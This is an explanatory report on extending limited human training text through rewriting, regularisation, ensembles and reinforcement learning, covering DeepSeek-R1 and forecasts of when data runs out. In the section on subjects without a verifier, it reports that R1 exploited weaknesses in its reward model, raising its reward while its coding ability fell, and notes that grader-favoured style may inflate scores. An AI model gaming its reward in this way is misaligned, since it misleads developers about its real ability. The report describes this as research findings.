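A developer can reword a text and keep its content instead of showing a model the same words again. The developer first cuts web pages into passages short enough for a model to restate without dropping details. Lecture slides from LMU Munich on WRAP, an early version of the method, give a limit of 300 tokens. The developer then prompts a model to restate each passage in a chosen style, such as in easy words, in the manner of Wikipedia, or as questions and answers. After filtering out bad output, the developer mixes the rest with the original pages. Tramel's example is a sentence about California generating 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, almost a fifth of it from solar power. The rewritten sentence changes the wording and order but keeps the place, year and amounts.

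Rewriting differs from the process that leads to model collapse, in which each model trains on the previous model's output and rare facts drop out by chance. A model that rewrites a page has that page in its prompt, so even a rare fact survives unless the model garbles it. Developers also normally rewrite the human originals rather than earlier rewrites, and keep the originals in the training set, so errors don't build up from one round to the next.

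Rewriting can't add facts missing from both the source page and the rewriting model's training data. A page from 2023 still describes the world of 2023 after ten rewrites. The model can also introduce mistakes, and nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested how rewritten text affects pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote Common Crawl pages in a Wikipedia-like style or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from the crawl, supplying the content itself. The researchers then trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens to compare web text alone, each kind of synthetic text alone, and mixtures.

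Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. But with larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. A finer search put the best share of rewritten text at about 30%. The textbooks alone did notably worse than web text, as one would expect from the work on model collapse, since they are the closest of the three to free-running output. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model beat those by a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one and, in the Wikipedia-like style, did worse.

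The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, and rewriting a messy page in clear English has some of the same effect as filtering. Developers may therefore already get part of the speed-up from filtering. Kang and colleagues also saw signs that synthetic data helps large models less than small ones.

A study from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, partly answers the filtering objection. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens of rewritten web text and compared it with carefully curated web text. Pages rewritten as tables, maths problems, lists of frequently asked questions or tutorials consistently beat the curated text, so rewriting must do more than clean up the source. They found no benefit from using models larger than 1 billion parameters to do the rewriting.

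*SynthLLM*, a system from Microsoft and several universities, departs further from the source text. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) used it to extract concepts from mathematical web pages, combine concepts from different pages into new questions, and generate the answers. They then continued training existing Llama models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3% on a standard test of competition mathematics, and the 3-billion one reached 60.0%. The study's better-known figures are extrapolations, in which gains diminish after about 300 billion tokens and the 8-billion model nears its best performance at 1 trillion tokens and the 3-billion one at 4 trillion. On the same fitted curves, the 3-billion model overtakes the 8-billion one by 1 trillion tokens, 83.1% to 82.6%, which is a good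 reason not to rely on them. Qin and colleagues also describe the work as a study of post-training, the later stages that refine a pretrained model, so it provides little evidence on whether synthetic data can replace web text.

### Rewriting in large models

Developers already rewrite text on a large scale. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nemotron-CC* that Nvidia does so because the filters that give the best benchmark scores discard 90% of web text, leaving too little for a 15-trillion-token training run like Llama 3.1's. Rewriting helps make up the shortfall. According to Tramel, the finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Producing the synthetic tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 15% as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset. DatologyAI, the data company behind *Eating the Rainbow*,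 reports pairing more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion from the web for Arcee AI's Trinity models. In *NeMo Data Designer*, another Nvidia paper, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) say that rewritten and augmented web text commonly contributes between tens of billions and trillions of tokens.

Tramel relays that for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on a single rewrite. Variety seems to matter at larger scales too. *BeyondWeb* (2025) identifies diverse rewriting strategies as critical for continued gains in training runs of trillions of tokens, and Tramel reports from the same study that gains from a single strategy flatten out during training.

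### The AI Index verdict

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is more sceptical, finding no definitive evidence that synthetic data "can fully offset real-data depletion" in pretraining. According to the report, mixtures of real and synthetic data can speed up training five to ten times, but "without surpassing real data in final model performance".

The five-to-ten figure matches the study by Kang and colleagues that the report links to, but the second part of the claim does not. Kang and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate the loss from each kind of data with an infinitely large model and endless text. Every mixture had a lower, and so better, estimated loss than web text alone. These are long extrapolations from small models, so the advantage is unproven, but it isn't fair to report that there is none. The AI Index also describes the SynthLLM models as "trained entirely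 on synthetic data", although they began as Llama models, which Meta had pretrained in the ordinary way.

The open question for Epoch's forecast is whether human text can yield a better model than it does now, rather than whether synthetic text can replace it. A developer who has used all the human text can still use it again. If a mixture of human text and rewrites trains five times faster, reaching the same loss with a fifth of the tokens, it needs only about a fifth of the human text. This counts the pages that went into the rewrites and assumes that a rewrite is about as long as its source. A five- to tenfold speed-up would then have the same effect as a stock of human text five to ten times larger, delaying exhaustion by 1.8 to 2.6 years.

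But Kang and colleagues' web-only models always had fresh pages to train on, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when the amount of human text is fixed and only the number of rewrites grows. If rewritten text should make up no more than about 30% of the training set, as their best ratio suggests, a fixed stock can grow to only 1.4 times its size. That limit is probably too strict, because the alternative to rewritten text in their search was fresh text, while a developer who has run out of fresh text would be choosing between rewriting and repeating.

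Researchers at Stanford have come closer to testing whether rewriting can make up for missing text. AIgazine reports that in 2026 they joined several synthetic versions of the same source material into one long "megadoc" and trained on that. The loss fell from about 3.55 with real data alone to about 3.34, and the gain was equivalent to having up to 1.8 times as much text, much less than five to ten times. The AI Index is right that rewriting hasn't been shown to make up fully for the missing text, but the evidence points to a partial gain, which makes Epoch's projected exhaustion date later.

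### Training methods for fixed text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model can get with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the network lowered the loss at first, but then the loss rose. They fixed this with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it, enlarging the network kept improving results. Lovelace and colleagues later found that raising weight decay tenfold cuts their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

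The second method was to train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, works because each network learns different patterns from the same text. Kim and colleagues found that the standard recipe would need 2.1 times as much text to match one network of 1.4 billion parameters with strong weight decay, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five. They estimate a limit of 5.2 times for infinitely many, infinitely large networks. The standard recipe already repeats its text, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

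Training an ensemble takes much more computation, however. The five networks have 7 billion parameters in total, whereas compute-optimal training on 200 million tokens would use about 10 million. Even a single pass over the data therefore takes 700 times as much computation, and the networks made several. With computation growing fourfold a year, a 700-fold increase takes almost five years. The finished model can take less computation to run. Kim and colleagues trained one small network on the real data and text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

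Kim and colleagues even got a gain from a single model. A 300-million-parameter network generated text without a prompt, and a new network of the same size, trained on this output and the real text, clearly outperformed its teacher. In the regression analysis of accumulated data, by contrast, adding model output never improves on the first model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student in effect forms an ensemble with its teacher, combining what the teacher learned with what the student learns from its own random start. The experiment ran for one round and kept the real data, so it doesn't contradict the findings on long chains, but it does show that unprompted output can be useful in pretraining without a verifier.

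Kim and colleagues' most striking figure, a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, is probably too high. They continued training 3-billion-parameter Llama models on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the larger run used the original settings. On the 4 billion tokens, updating the model's parameters after smaller batches of text alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the larger run might have gained from that too.

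Another option is to change what the model learns to predict. Diffusion language models learn to fill in words blanked out anywhere in a passage. The blanks change on each pass, so the task is somewhat different each time a text is repeated. Lovelace and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ni and colleagues showing that a model's tolerance for repetition depends on its training objective.

The table converts the main gains into delays, assuming that training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year.

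| Source | Method | How much further the text goes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | One-third rewritten text, with fresh web text available | 5 to 10 times | 1.8 to 2.6 years |
| AIgazine | Megadocs | Up to 1.8 times | 0.7 years |
| Kim and colleagues | Strong weight decay, one network | 2.1 times | 0.8 years |
| Kim and colleagues | Ensemble of five | 3.75 times | 1.5 years |
| Kim and colleagues | Unlimited ensemble (extrapolated) | 5.2 times | 1.9 years |

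All of these come from small models. Kim and colleagues' largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves imply that the gains persist with more text, but Epoch's effective stock is almost 200,000 times larger than that dataset. One also can't simply multiply the rows together, because rewriting a page and training on it again are two ways of getting at the same information. Each method delays exhaustion only once, after which developers need either another method as good or training sets that grow more slowly.

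## Reasoning traces and reinforcement learning as sources of data

Reinforcement learning needs far less human writing than repetition and rewriting, which get more out of existing human text. The developer supplies problems and a way to check the answers, and the model produces the training data by trying to solve the problems. Since 2024, developers have used this method after pretraining to make "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer.

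In this training, the developer picks a problem with a checkable answer, such as a competition maths question or a programming task with unit tests. The model makes several attempts, each with a reasoning trace (the step-by-step working) and a final answer. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and repeats the process with more problems.

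The Chinese lab DeepSeek decides how strongly to push each attempt up or down by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same problem. The result is the attempt's "group-relative advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single success in eight would get +2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Useful problems are therefore those it solves some of the time. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have only a 15% chance of including a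 success.

### What the verifier adds

In the chains of models that collapsed, each model learned from whatever the previous one produced, including its mistakes. A verifier adds information from outside the chain. When a program fails its unit tests, for example, the developer learns something about it that the model may not have been able to work out.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that a network could produce good answers without being able to pick them out. They trained it on 200,000 examples to estimate the eigenvalues of small matrices, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1%. The network's first answer was correct 20.2% of the time. Its 50 most likely answers included a correct one 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time.

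The researchers then trained new networks on the first one's answers to up to 10 million matrices. Networks trained on unchecked answers performed worse than the first, even with 50 times the original amount of data. When a perfect verifier kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

An imperfect verifier can also work. Suppose a fraction p of the answers is wrong, and the verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means

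p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

For a simple two-way classification task with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that a model trained on the answers a verifier keeps is perfect if fewer than half of them are wrong, and always wrong if more than half are. If 80% of the original answers are wrong, the verifier has to be more than four times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. The requirement was looser for the eigenvalue networks, where the new network outperformed the old one once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers.

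### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented use of the loop on a large model. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied reinforcement learning directly, with no worked solutions to imitate. At each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Simple rules checked the answers to maths, science and logic questions, and test cases checked the programs. The model also earned a reward for separating its working from its answer.

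After 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for US high-school students. It had also learned to write much longer answers and go back over its own work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Part of the gain comes from working for longer, since scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in the run.

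R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up traces and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then used this model to generate solutions, kept about 600,000 with correct answers, and added 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks. Finally, it fine-tuned the base model on the combined set and ran another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 39.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model, and 65.9% against 36.2% on a programming test.

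R1 gained much less in factual knowledge. It scored 30.1% on a test of obscure facts in English, against V3's 24.9%, but on a Chinese counterpart it scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%. Practice at maths and programming doesn't teach a model about recent events, so reasoning traces are a poor substitute for new text about the world.

### The effect on the forecast

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data and generated trillions more. The estimate for human-provided data looks about right. By DeepSeek's figures, the maths, science and logic questions total 13 million tokens, and the programming problems add more.

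"Trillions" is almost certainly too high, though. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated 2 trillion tokens by assuming 65,536 attempts per step, the number in an earlier DeepSeek paper, but DeepSeek has since disclosed that it used 512. At Epoch's average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, R1-Zero generated about 20 billion tokens. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the total would have been 200 billion, and R1's later stages took less than half as much computing time as R1-Zero. The ratio of generated to human tokens is then roughly a thousand to one, rather than a hundred thousand to one.

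These tokens also add less new information than one might expect from their number. A right-or-wrong mark contains at most one bit, so the marks on all 5.3 million R1-Zero attempts would take up no more storage than a novel in plain text.

Still, the loop lets developers use more computation without collecting much more human text, a possibility Epoch's original formula did not include. Developers had plenty of room to increase that computation in early 2025, because R1's reinforcement learning had used only about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining its base model.

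How much this helps depends on whether pretraining keeps growing. If a developer moves half of its computation to reinforcement learning, pretraining needs less text by a factor of √2, which postpones exhaustion by 0.4 years under the delay rule. Moving 90% postpones it by 1.3 years. If pretraining then grows as before, the text still runs out. To avoid running out altogether, the developer has to hold pretraining roughly constant and put all further growth in computation into reinforcement learning, which is worth doing only if reinforcement learning keeps making models more capable.

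### Does the loop teach anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that current reinforcement learning methods mostly make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. If so, the gains will eventually run out unless pretraining improves too.

Their evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 15.5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% for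 the trained model.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one maths test, a base model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a small model trained on traces from R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k, presumably because the traces contained methods new to it.

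Some later results support this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school maths problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The same study found that longer training brought a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

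One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. This weakens Yue and colleagues' case in mathematics, although they had checked the reasoning on a few dozen of the hardest problems by hand and found that both models usually produced at least one sound solution. The objection doesn't affect their programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

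Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They found that trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, as well as expressions of unfamiliar shapes.

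*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a reason for such differences. Its models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, passing the result of each to the next. Reinforcement learning extended this skill to chains of three to five problems if the models had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it had no effect, even though the models could solve each problem separately. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. One would expect this from the advantage formula, which gives a model nothing to learn from if it never succeeds.

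Most of these experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer and short training runs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a trained model overtake its base model at large k. Their results are still evidence against expecting the same progress from the reinforcement learning loop alone if pretraining is held constant.

### Subjects without a verifier

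Rules and test cases can't grade answers to general tasks such as writing, so for these DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It trained this scoring model on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had judged, and used the scores as rewards. R1's training included these rewards only in the last 400 steps, because with more steps R1 began to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

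That final round raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1% to 87.6%. But another language model grades the answers, so some of the improvement may come from writing in a style that such models score highly.

A more capable model is not necessarily better at selecting training data. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then used a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, to select which ones to train on. This worked about as well as choosing at random. Having Llama-2 select from its own summaries worked better, perhaps because it favoured articles that were easy to learn from. Selecting by similarity to human-written summaries worked best, but a developer who has run out of human text can't do that.

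Model judges are more dependable when they have something definite to check. DeepSeek had V3 compare answers with a known solution when simple rules couldn't mark them. Luo and colleagues' small gain, described earlier, also relied on a stronger model checking answers. Neither example tests whether models can judge work with no correct answer, and the case that the loop can replace human text for that kind of work is still weak.

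The range of tasks that can be checked automatically is growing. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to check this way, but a developer can now have the model write proofs in a formal language that a proof checker such as Lean can verify.

### Where the problems come from

The loop also needs problems. R1's came mostly from people: 26,000 questions from maths exams and competitions, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 software bugs from GitHub, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A program had generated some of the logic problems. DeepSeek also collected several thousand contest problems whose official tests were not public. It had a model write new tests, then used people's correct and incorrect submissions to find out which ones worked.

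As models improve, they come to solve some training problems on every attempt and learn nothing more from them. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, warned that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied, difficult problems. The need for such problems explains some of the purchases of company files described earlier. Data companies turn these files into practice environments where an AI agent carries out a job and a program checks the result.

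Checking realistic work also takes time. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 improved on V3 by only seven points on a test of real bug fixes.

Developers can get more training out of the problems they already have by combining them into new ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so the gains could reflect greater reliability rather than new abilities.

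### What followed the predicted slowdown

Epoch AI's May 2025 article also predicted that computation for reasoning training could not keep growing at its current pace for long. OpenAI had used ten times as much computation to train its reasoning model o3 as to train o1, released four months earlier. If such jumps continued, reasoning training would account for most of the computation in the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

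Developers publish too little to show whether the growth in computation slowed on schedule, but progress in capabilities did not slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task models can complete in half of attempts was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, the latter on a new and harder set of tasks. However, these tasks have checkable answers, so one would expect reinforcement learning to help most with this kind of work.

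It is hard to tell how much of this progress reinforcement learning caused. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI did not release the first of them, o1, until that September. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 more directly with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and finds that o1 did far better in maths and science without a large increase in training computation. Even R1-Zero's gains came partly from pretraining, because DeepSeek says its base model had already been trained on a large amount of worked mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

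AI has also proved mathematical results that nobody could have copied from existing text. In September 2026, according to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes where the method came from. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, an old question about the geometry of high-dimensional shapes. The disproof passed checks in Lean, a proof-checking program.

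Such proofs limit what follows from Yue and colleagues' finding. When a computer can recognise a correct answer, a model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts is already useful, because developers can train the next model on that success. What a base model can reach in many attempts is therefore not a fixed limit on what later models can do. But only a capable base model will succeed even once, and OpenAI has not published a comparison showing how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and running so many agents each contributed to these results.
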